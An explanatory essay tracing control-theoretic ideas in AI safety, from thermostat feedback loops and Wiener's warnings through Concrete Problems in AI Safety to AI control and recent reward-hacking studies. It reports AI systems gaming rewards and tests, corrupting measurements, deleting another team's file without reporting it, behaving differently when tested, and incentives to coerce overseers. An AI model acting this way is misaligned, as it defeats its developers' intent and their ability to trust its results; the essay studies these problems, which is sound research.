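# Control-Theoretic Approaches to AI Safety, from Concrete Problems (2016) to AI Control (2023) and After

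## Feedback loops and the two meanings of control

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to keep a changing system near a desired state. A controller measures the system, compares the measurement with what the designers want, and acts to reduce the difference. Aircraft, chemical plants, power grids and cars all depend on controllers. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is a much younger field, whose researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or unintended goals. Since 2016 they have repeatedly used ideas from control theory. Some use equations to prove that a system stays within bounds. Others borrow only the vocabulary, or describe a feedback loop without calling it one. How useful these ideas are depends on details that the vocabulary can hide: what is measured, who or what makes the correction and how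 quickly, and what must be true for the correction to work.

### The parts of a loop

A room with a thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. The room is the *controlled system*, which engineers call the plant. The temperature on the dial, say 20 °C, is the *set point*. The thermometer is the *sensor*, and the heater is the *actuator*, which carries out the correction. The *controller* is the rule that sets the amount of heat based on the difference between the set point and the measured temperature. A cold night or an open window is a *disturbance*, an influence on the room that does not come from the controller.

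With a thermostat, the heater changes the temperature, and the temperature then changes how much the heater runs. This is a *feedback loop*, or closed loop. A heater on a timer works in *open loop* because it runs for the same half hour every morning, whatever the weather.

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a widely used textbook, describes sensing, computation and actuation as the core of the subject. Its example of a car's speed controller shows why engineers like feedback so much. When the driver raises the set speed from 25 to 30 metres per second, the car reaches it in about five seconds whether it weighs 1,000 or 3,000 kilograms. The controller doesn't need the car's weight, because it measures the speed and keeps correcting it. For anyone who hopes to manage an AI model, the main attraction of feedback is that it can work without a full understanding of the system, since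 nobody fully understands the model's inner workings.

However, feedback can make a system unstable, which Åström and Murray name as its chief drawback. Even a household thermostat needs some care, because the heater and thermometer both respond late. A good thermostat therefore switches the heat off slightly before the room reaches the set point.

### A worked example

Let *e* be the error, the set point minus the temperature, so that *e* = 2 means the room is two degrees too cold. At each step the heater raises the temperature by *k* times the error, where *k* is the *gain*, the strength of the correction. Meanwhile the room loses *d* degrees to the outside. The next error is then

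e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) + d

If k = 0.5 and d = 1, and the room starts at 20 °C, the error goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. At an error of 2, the heater supplies 0.5 × 2 = 1 degree per step, which is just what the room loses, so the temperature settles at 18 °C. In general, the leftover error is d/k.

Engineers call this *proportional* correction. Because the heater gives heat only in response to an error, some error must remain to offset the continuing heat loss. A higher gain shrinks this error but does not remove it. Åström and Murray (2020, 2nd ed.) show the same thing for a slightly more complicated system, where gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 of the requested change. The response also swings more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable.

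The cure is to let the controller keep a running total of past errors and act on that as well. Write S(t) for the total up to and including step *t*, and give it a weight of 0.1:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.5·e(t) − 0.1·S(t) + 1

Suppose the room starts at the stuck position, e = 2, and the controller begins keeping a running total of the errors. The first four errors are 2, 1.8, 1.52 and 1.23. By the tenth step, the room is about 0.13 degrees too cold. The total climbs towards 10. At 10, it supplies 0.1 × 10 = 1 degree per step by itself, so the heater covers the loss with no error.

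This is *integral* correction. Åström and Murray give a short general proof that it works. Suppose the heater's output and the error both settle to constant values. If the error settled anywhere except zero, the running total would keep growing, and so would the output, which contradicts the assumption that it settled. The proof doesn't require an accurate model of the room, but it does require the loop to settle, and too much integral correction can prevent that.

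*Derivative* correction responds to how fast the error is changing. In effect it extends the current trend a short way into the future, and eases off when the error is already falling. Adding the three together gives the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), whose output is

u = k_p·e + k_i·∫e dt + k_d·de/dt

Most industrial control is no more elaborate than this. Åström and Murray cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, which found that 97% used PID feedback. Engineers often leave out the derivative part. Among controllers for more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% used only the proportional and integral parts, and 3.7% used all three. One reason is that the derivative part extends the trend in the sensor's readings, which amplifies any noise in them and can make control worse.

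If there is no heat loss (d = 0), the unit can cool as well as heat, and the correction is again only proportional, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. The error dies out if that factor is between −1 and 1, which means *k* is between 0 and 2. With k = 1.5, the factor is −0.5, so the room overshoots the target temperature at every step, but the size of the error halves each time.

Suppose next that the thermometer reading arrives one step late. The controller then corrects an error that has already changed:

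e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

Whether this settles depends on the solutions in which the error is multiplied by a constant factor λ at each step. Substituting gives λ² − λ + k = 0. For positive *k* up to ¼, both roots lie between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without oscillating. For *k* above ¼, the roots are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √k per step. They die out only if *k* is below 1. The table shows both versions with *k* = 1.5, for a room that was 8 degrees too cold at the start and at the step before it.

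| Step | Error without delay | Error with one step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −16 |
| 3 | −1 | −10 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 29 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 7 | −0.06 | −35.5 |
| 8 | 0.03 | −47.5 |

The problem starts at step 1, when the room is already 4 degrees too warm. The controller is still using the old reading of 8 degrees too cold, so it adds another 12 degrees of heat. Both columns have the same room, heater and rule, and differ only in the age of the information. That difference determines whether the loop has *stability*, meaning that errors die out or stay bounded.

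A correction that enlarges the deviation it responds to is *positive feedback*, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the system howls. Negative feedback reduces the deviation. Late correction can make negative feedback positive for part of each swing, as it does at step 1. Positive feedback can also be useful. Åström and Murray point out that living cells use it to switch quickly from one state to another, usually with some limit that stops the growth.

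A designer who cannot shorten the delay can avoid a runaway by lowering the gain, k, so that the loop corrects more gently. But under proportional correction, a steady disturbance d leaves an error of d/k, so lowering the gain also makes the loop less accurate.

### When the sensor is wrong

If the room loses heat again and the controller keeps its integral term, but the thermometer reads three degrees too warm, the controller receives *e* − 3 instead of *e*. The running total keeps changing until *e* − 3 reaches zero, at *e* = 3. The display then shows 20 °C while the room is at 17 °C. Raising the gain or waiting longer does not correct this error.

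A thermostat can correct for heat loss of unknown size because the loss lowers the temperature it measures. It can't detect an error in its own thermometer, so someone has to find the error from outside the loop, by checking a second thermometer or noticing that the room is cold. AI developers often use a human rater or another AI model as the sensor. The training loop likewise can't detect the rater's consistent mistakes, so the trained system learns them.

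Even an accurate sensor may measure too little. *Observability* is the degree to which a system's internal state can be worked out from its measurements. If a house has two rooms and a thermometer in only one, an engineer with a good model of the house can infer the other room's temperature from how fast the measured room cools, as long as heat leaks through the wall between them. If the wall is a perfect insulator, the other room's temperature can't be inferred from the thermometer's data. *Controllability* is whether the available actuators can bring the system to any state the designer might choose. A heater in one room can warm the other through a leaky wall, but not through a perfectly insulating one.

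### Agents, rewards and language models

Much of AI research describes the same loop in different terms. An *agent* chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose. After each action, the agent receives a number called the *reward*. In *reinforcement learning*, it adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time.

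*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. One possible policy is "search when high, recharge when low". The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and a person has to rescue it. The designer who chose those numbers decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that a rescue is as bad as missing three cans.

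A footnote in the chapter matches the terms agent, environment and action to the engineers' terms controller, controlled system and control signal. Here the AI system is the controller. AI safety mostly reverses the roles, treating the AI system as the controlled system and its developers, its training process or a monitoring program as the controller. An AI system can have both roles at once, because one feedback loop can contain another. In another of the chapter's examples, a learning agent runs a vat of bacteria by choosing target temperatures and stirring rates, and simpler controllers then drive the heaters and motors to meet those targets. One could add an outer loop in which engineers watch the agent and retrain it when the product comes out wrong.

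A reward also differs from a set point in a way that matters for safety. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1992) divides control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the controller follows a reference, as a thermostat does. In optimal control, which includes reinforcement learning, the controller maximises or minimises some measure of performance and may have no reference to follow. A thermostat set to 20 °C stops heating once the room reaches that temperature. An agent that maximises a reward has no comparable stopping point unless its designers build one in, so it will exploit any gap between the reward and what they wanted as far as its abilities allow. The textbook chapter gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

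The other kind of system is the *language model*, the technology behind chatbots, which is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A neural network is a long chain of simple functions, called layers, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Developers can connect a language model to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter so that it works as an agent.

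Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, treat the layers of a network as steps in time. The numbers computed at each layer are the state of a system, the weights are the control input, and training is a problem of open-loop control design. The control is open loop because the weights at each layer don't depend on the state that a particular input has produced. The training process as a whole looks more like a closed loop, since developers measure the network's mistakes, change the weights and measure again. This loop ends when training ends, so a finished model's mistakes don't change its weights unless somebody collects those mistakes and trains the model again.

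Control theorists have also begun to study the controllability, observability and stability of language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that does this by treating a model's internal activity as the state of a dynamical system. It describes the field as fragmented, with no unified framework. The mathematics of a thermostat does not carry over directly, because honesty and harmlessness, unlike temperature, are not single numbers with an agreed method of measurement.

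### Wiener's warning

The idea that one theory of feedback could cover machines, animals and people goes back to the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. According to Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, it grew out of wartime work on a new anti-aircraft gun. Engineers already knew feedback from steam-engine governors and thermostats. *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how the new field began by extending the concept as far as possible, to living organisms and intentional human action. Wiener named the field cybernetics, after the Greek word for a steersman, and set it out in 1948 in *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines.

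Twelve years later, Wiener (1960) returned to the subject in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, where he argued against the belief that a machine can only do what people have put into it and therefore always remains open to correction. His evidence was a draughts program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener allowed that people might be able to understand any machine in principle, but he objected that they might not understand it until long after it had finished its task.

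Wiener argued that human intervention is itself a feedback action, so a person needs both the power to stop a machine and the ability to know, early enough, that it should stop. He compared lacking this knowledge to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand up because the body's sense of its own position fails. Someone with an off-switch but no timely information is in a similar condition, with a working actuator but, in the terms used above, no working sensor.

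His most famous sentence follows from this. If we use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for us to step in, he wrote, we need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want. Wiener asked for a correct purpose in advance because he was describing a case in which correction along the way has failed. In his example of a bottle factory, the purpose is wrong and the correction comes too late. The owner programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. With weekly sales figures and a working off-switch, he would have made perhaps a week or two of surplus bottles under the same instruction.

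Apart from the draughts program, Wiener argued mostly from fables and imagined cases, such as the sorcerer's apprentice and a machine that wins a war game on points but sacrifices the nation's survival. These examples make the risk easy to understand but are little evidence of how likely it is. Wiener also described a problem that faster sensors would not solve. He observed that slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He expected the same conflict with more capable machines.

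### Two meanings of control

Åström and Murray warn that the word "control" has many meanings, which vary between communities. They define it as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international conference, similarly describes the engineers' usage as managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome despite disturbances and uncertainty, often in a feedback loop. Both a thermostat and a monitor that flags a chatbot's bad answers so that its developers can correct it fit this description.

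Since a 2023 proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues, "AI control" has also had a narrower meaning, referring to safeguards meant to hold even if the AI system works against its overseers. Bad weather can disturb the temperature a thermostat regulates, but it does not adapt to exploit the thermometer's errors. A capable AI system might behave well when it detects a test and differently when it does not. In the thermometer example, this would be as if the room could set the three-degree error itself and change it after each recalibration. Last month's average error rate is then a poor guide to the error that matters. By contrast, the problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016 were about accidents, and the engineers' meaning of control covers most of them.

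Neither meaning of control implies the other. Many feedback loops assume nothing about hostile intent, and a safeguard against a hostile system may contain no feedback loop. For example, a filter may inspect each proposed action and block the dangerous ones before they take effect. This is closer to what Åström and Murray call *feedforward*, in which the controller measures a disturbance and counteracts it before it causes any error. Feedforward depends on a good model of what the disturbance will do, because no later measurement corrects a bad prediction.

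The 2025 Singapore agenda covers both meanings of control in a single chapter, which includes off-switches and override protocols as well as new techniques for very powerful systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes control-undermining capabilities and behaviours as already a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It adds that leading developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.

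## The 2016 cleaning robot: side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. Williams and Yampolskiy called the paper a landmark in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021).

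*Concrete Problems* defines an accident as a case where a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Deliberate misuse is a separate problem. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. *Concrete Problems* argues that such scenarios made the debate needlessly speculative, so it focuses on problems that researchers could study in the systems of the day.

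"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective, so even perfect learning would lead to harm. With scalable oversight, the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check for it often. In the other two problems, the objective is right, but the system has learned too little or learned from the wrong data. It may then do harm while exploring, or when it meets conditions unlike those in its training. The paper illustrates all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

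| Problem | What the robot might do | As a fault in a feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean | The set point leaves out things that matter |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes | The controlled system corrupts the measurement |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone, because it can rarely ask people what they have lost | The accurate sensor costs too much to use often |
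| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | The harm comes before any correction |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | The controller suits other conditions |

The last column is an interpretation, because Amodei and colleagues described the problems in the language of machine learning and drew on control engineering in only a few places. They cited reachability analysis, which computes which states a system can reach, as a way to improve a policy while keeping the system where a known cautious policy can still return it to safety. They linked limits on exploration to H-infinity control, a method of designing controllers for the worst disturbance of a given size. They also praised the engineers who had formally verified the entire US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that formal verification is often infeasible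 for modern machine learning.

### A set point that leaves things out

Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If it earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance.

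A household thermostat has the same gap. It controls temperature but not humidity, which falls as the heater runs. This rarely matters, because a heater can do so little. An agent with many possible actions may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task, since its objective assigns no value to the rest of the room.

Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings partly to suit themselves, and an arbitrary change is more likely to worsen that arrangement than improve it. They also noted that side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. They therefore hoped to find a general remedy and considered several.

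The simplest is to penalise change. Let s₀ be the state of the room at the start, s(t) its state at step *t*, and *d* some measure of the distance between two states. With a weight *w*, the robot then receives

reward − w·d(s(t), s₀)

However, the robot will resist every change, including those it did not cause. If someone puts a mug on a desk, the room moves away from s₀, and the robot can recover some reward by taking the mug away. In control terms, the penalty makes the starting state a set point for the whole room, and the robot treats everyone else's activity as a disturbance to cancel.

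A better penalty compares the room with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing:

reward − w·d(s(t), s_null(t))

The mug is now in both states, so the robot incurs no penalty for it. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it. *Concrete Problems* suggested comparing with a safe but inefficient policy instead. Both penalties also depend heavily on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan counts as constant if the description contains "fan on", and as constantly changing if it contains the position of the blades. Treating this as a feedback loop is also difficult, because no sensor can measure s_null when the robot did not stand still. The designer has to estimate s_null from a model of the room, so errors in the model become errors in the penalty.

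The third idea is to penalise influence, meaning the power to cause side effects, whether or not the robot uses it. A cleaning robot should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to pour the water out. One existing measure of influence is *empowerment*, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions could convey to the future state of its environment. An agent in a locked room has more empowerment if it has the key.

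*Concrete Problems* showed that empowerment is a poor measure of an agent's impact. An agent that can either press or leave alone a button that cuts the power to a million homes gets only one bit of empowerment from that choice. Conversely, if a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, although its impact may be small. A penalty on empowerment could even lead a robot to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

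### Keeping future tasks possible

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) started from a different question, which was why a broken vase matters. They answered that someone may later want to put flowers in it, so they gave the agent a bonus for leaving the environment in a state that still allowed the agent to carry out other tasks.

A future task here means reaching some goal state. If the agent needs *n* steps to get there, the task contributes γⁿ to the bonus, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a goal ten steps away contributes about 0.6, and a goal that has become unreachable contributes nothing. The bonus is proportional to the average of these contributions over all possible goals. Breaking a vase makes every goal with an intact vase unreachable, which lowers the bonus, so the designer doesn't have to mention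 vases.

On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues' example is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, any future task involving the sushi is impossible, so the agent can protect its bonus by taking the dish off the belt. To prevent this, they imagined a second agent that had done nothing since the start. If that agent would need *m* steps to reach the goal, the contribution becomes γ to the power of *n* or *m*, whichever is larger. The second agent lets the customer eat the sushi, so it can no longer reach any goal that involves the sushi. For those goals *m* is infinite, and the real agent gains nothing from saving the dish. They proved that in an environment without randomness, no policy earns a larger total bonus than doing nothing.

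They tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase. In another, the agent has to move a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. Two more worlds contain several boxes and coins for the agent to collect. The table gives the average number of side effects per run or, in the sushi world, the average number of times the agent interfered with the sushi.

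| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| For future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The second row shows the weakness of the common approach, which rewards the agent for being able to undo what it has done. Both ways of pushing the box make the exact starting state unreachable, so the agent loses its extra reward either way and takes the shorter route. When some irreversible change is unavoidable, this reward gives the agent no reason to avoid a more harmful one.

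The missing entries show that the method was far from practical use. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the three-coin world, which is still a tiny puzzle. The neural network could handle that world, and it cut the side effects from three to about one.

The comparison with doing nothing also depends on when it starts. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door. Some earlier methods restarted the comparison at every step. Once the agent is outside, such a method takes the open door as given and treats the broken vase as something that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues started the comparison at the beginning, when the door was shut, so the agent has a reason to close it. This also deals with the heavy box, since a robot that had stood still from the start would never have picked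 it up. However, they assumed the do-nothing policy was already specified, and acknowledged that in many settings it is not obvious what that policy should be.

Agents now cause this kind of damage in ordinary computer work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion was a side effect, like the cleaning robot knocking over a vase, but Gray Swan counts it as reward hacking, so the two problems are harder to separate in test results than in theory.

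### Six ways to corrupt a measurement

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes reward hacking as exploiting a clever, easy solution that formally satisfies an objective but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, which makes its sensor reading false. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes to clean. The count is then accurate, but it counts something the designer did not really want.

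Both cases are worse than the thermometer with its fixed three-degree error, because a learning agent can cause the error itself. The error increases the agent's reward, so training reinforces whatever behaviour causes it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* traces reward hacking to six sources. The robot closing its eyes is an example of *partially observed goals*. The goal is a clean office, but the robot can only confirm this through imperfect perception, so the designer bases the reward on what the robot perceives. In principle, some reward defined on the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it is usually too complicated to use.

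The second source is *complicated systems*. The more complex an agent and its available strategies, the more likely it is that some bug lets it reach the reward by an unintended route. Complexity has also caused trouble in control engineering, even with nothing like a reward to exploit. Williams and Yampolskiy describe adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating the behaviour of the system they regulate. Such a controller could run smoothly for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate. While it ran smoothly, its readings carried too little information to keep the estimates accurate, so they slowly drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller settled down again. Designers could not predict the problem because it appeared only when the controller was running the real system.

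*Abstract rewards* are a third source of reward hacking. No simple sensor can detect whether an answer is helpful, so developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to judge it. An agent may then find inputs that the network scores far too highly. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one that games the scoring, and still found severe failures on particular kinds of gaming.

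Reward hacking can also arise through *Goodhart's law*, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In an ordinary office, a robot that cleans more also uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for the bleach it uses. If a typical mess takes 0.1 litres, the robot can pour a five-litre can down the drain and earn as much as it would for cleaning 50 messes. Bleach use is a good measure of cleaning only as long as nothing is trying to increase it.

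*Feedback loops* can make an objective amplify itself. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of a program that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which brings them more clicks and makes them more popular still. This is positive feedback, as in a howling microphone. If two advertisements are equally good but one happens to be a click ahead, and its lead grows by 20% each round, the lead is about 38 clicks after twenty rounds. The clicks were supposed to measure which advertisement was more useful, but by then the difference mostly reflects early luck.

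The last source of reward hacking is *environmental embedding*. A physical device has to compute the reward, though textbooks treat it as something the environment gives the agent. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with that device and give itself any score it likes, which researchers call *wireheading*. *Concrete Problems* describes this as particularly hard to avoid, and especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

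In 2016 developers could mostly fix these problems as they went along. A company whose advertising system ran into a bad feedback loop lost some revenue and replaced the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted worse problems with agents that act over longer periods, partly because an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to stop using it.

### Four defences and their limits

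*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls its remedies preliminary and states the weaknesses of most of them. *Reward capping* sets a maximum on what the agent can earn. This removes the attraction of unlikely strategies with enormous rewards, such as exploiting a bug that returns a score of a billion. It doesn't stop the robot from shutting its eyes, because if the cap is one point per step for an office without visible messes, a robot that sees nothing still earns that point. The designer may also need to cap the total reward, not just the reward at each step.

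With *multiple rewards*, the designer scores the agent on several measurements and might average them or count only the lowest. Counting only the lowest is stricter, because the agent must then inflate every measurement to get a high score. Some bad behaviour can still inflate them all, such as hiding a mess under a rug, where neither the camera nor the office manager can see it.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching programming agents that cheat: extra tests that the agent had not seen, a language model as judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests improved detection only minimally. An extra measurement helps only if it catches what the others miss, and it can confuse people when the readings disagree. Williams and Yampolskiy recount that two pressure gauges gave conflicting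 information during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which made it harder to work out what was happening.

A more ambitious proposal is to make the reward function an agent too, because an agent keeps searching for flaws in a reward function that stays fixed. This *adversarial reward function* would search for situations that the first agent rates highly but a person would rate poorly. To work, it would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, in what *Concrete Problems* calls "a somewhat subtle sense". The designer would then have a second powerful agent, which needs a sound objective of its own.

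A more modest version has people search for the flaws before the agent does. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected past cases of reward hacking, sorted them into eight recurring flaws in how tests are built, and developed BenchJack, a tool for auditing tests for AI agents. They argue that such tests should be secure by design, as other software should.

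*Trip wires* are weaknesses that the designer plants and monitors. If an agent exploits one, an alarm goes off and the agent stops. *Concrete Problems* presents trip wires mainly as a diagnostic, and warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking in 21 text-based games. In each game, the player has access to a mock file system with a planted loophole. Depending on the game, the loophole is a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, or a file that lets the player read or rewrite the opponent's instructions. A program records each use of the loophole, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the model cheated. Over sets of three games, the 12 language models used a loophole 17.2% of the time on average, from 8.5% for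 GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The averages don't show how much each model's behaviour varied between loopholes. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of its sets. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of its sets and rewrote them in under 6%. A model's behaviour at one trip wire is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave at another. A score of zero is also ambiguous, since the model may have respected the rules, failed to find the loophole, or recognised a trap.

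### Reward hacking in frontier models

The cleaning robot was imaginary, and early real cases involved programs with no understanding of what their designers wanted, whereas language models have some. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. On one large set of programming tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set of tasks from AI research, and o3 cheated in every run of one of those tasks. METR offered several possible reasons, including that the second set was harder and that it let the model see the whole scoring program. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, the testers asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

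Clearer instructions can reduce reward hacking, but the effect varies a great deal between settings and hacking often persists, so an unclear set point is not the whole problem. On one task, METR told o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, and it still cheated in most runs. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found cheating in ten runs out of ten. Clearer instructions did not help there either, but an instruction that described the situation more fully reduced the figure to three in ten. In Roth and colleagues' games, forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models they tested for this, but did not eliminate them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) similarly reports that prohibitions during training delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

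Training is a likely source of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic office and programming tasks that contained shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or copying answers from a file left next to the data. Two Claude models from Anthropic never exploited the shortcuts, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model as R1-Zero, exploited them only 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero was trained further by reinforcement learning, whereas V3 learned mainly from examples. The gap between the two appeared in all four families of tasks. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning is linked to reward hacking, but the two models also differ in other ways, and Thaman does not present the comparison as a controlled test of reinforcement learning.

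Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did the training themselves in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, so they could watch the effect develop. They used a set of small grid worlds from 2017 that keep two scores. The agent sees one score, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wanted. One world resembles the example of the robot that shuts its eyes. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make all the plants look watered. Without any special training, GPT-5-mini got a visible score of 13.3 in this world and a hidden score of 3.4.

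In another of the worlds, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a circular course, but it earns points for passing arrows along the way. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible score, and both learned to move back and forth over a single arrow. Their visible score rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near zero, out of a possible 50 or so. Before training, the models had scored badly on both measures, without such a gap. The researchers think the models were competent enough to find a nearby source of points at once, and that training reinforced this behavior before they tried a full lap. Longer memories, prompts that encouraged exploration and more detailed feedback on individual steps did not help in the worlds where the researchers tried them.

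Training did not always produce such a large gap between the visible and hidden scores. In a world with a shortcut that the agent should avoid even when no supervisor is present, the largest model reached a hidden score of about 25 and a visible score of 40. These are also toy problems, and the prompts did not state the goal. When the researchers told one untrained model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so part of the failure came from leaving the goal out of the prompt.

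Task difficulty also affects reward hacking. Thaman made the legitimate route through each task longer while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and all 13 models exploited them more often. Even the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, although a rise this small in a single model could be chance. Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more as their games were made harder.

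This may explain why the most recent results seem to conflict. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests of ordinary tasks in late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% on Gray Swan's tracker. But in *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading programming models hard problems they had not seen before, and nearly all of them tried to find the answer instead of working it out, even though the environment didn't contain it. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer did leak.

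Some developers have made cheating rare on everyday work, but the tendency returns when a task is hard to complete honestly. Rates from different tests are not directly comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting any rate with details such as whether the model could inspect the scoring code, how many times it ran, and who decided what counted as an exploit.

### Loops that form after training

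The self-reinforcing advertisements have a counterpart in language models. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model's outputs change the world and the model then reads the results. In their leading example, an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The model's weights stay the same, and its behavior changes entirely because of what it reads. A test with a fixed list of questions would miss this, because the model's answers don't affect what it reads next.

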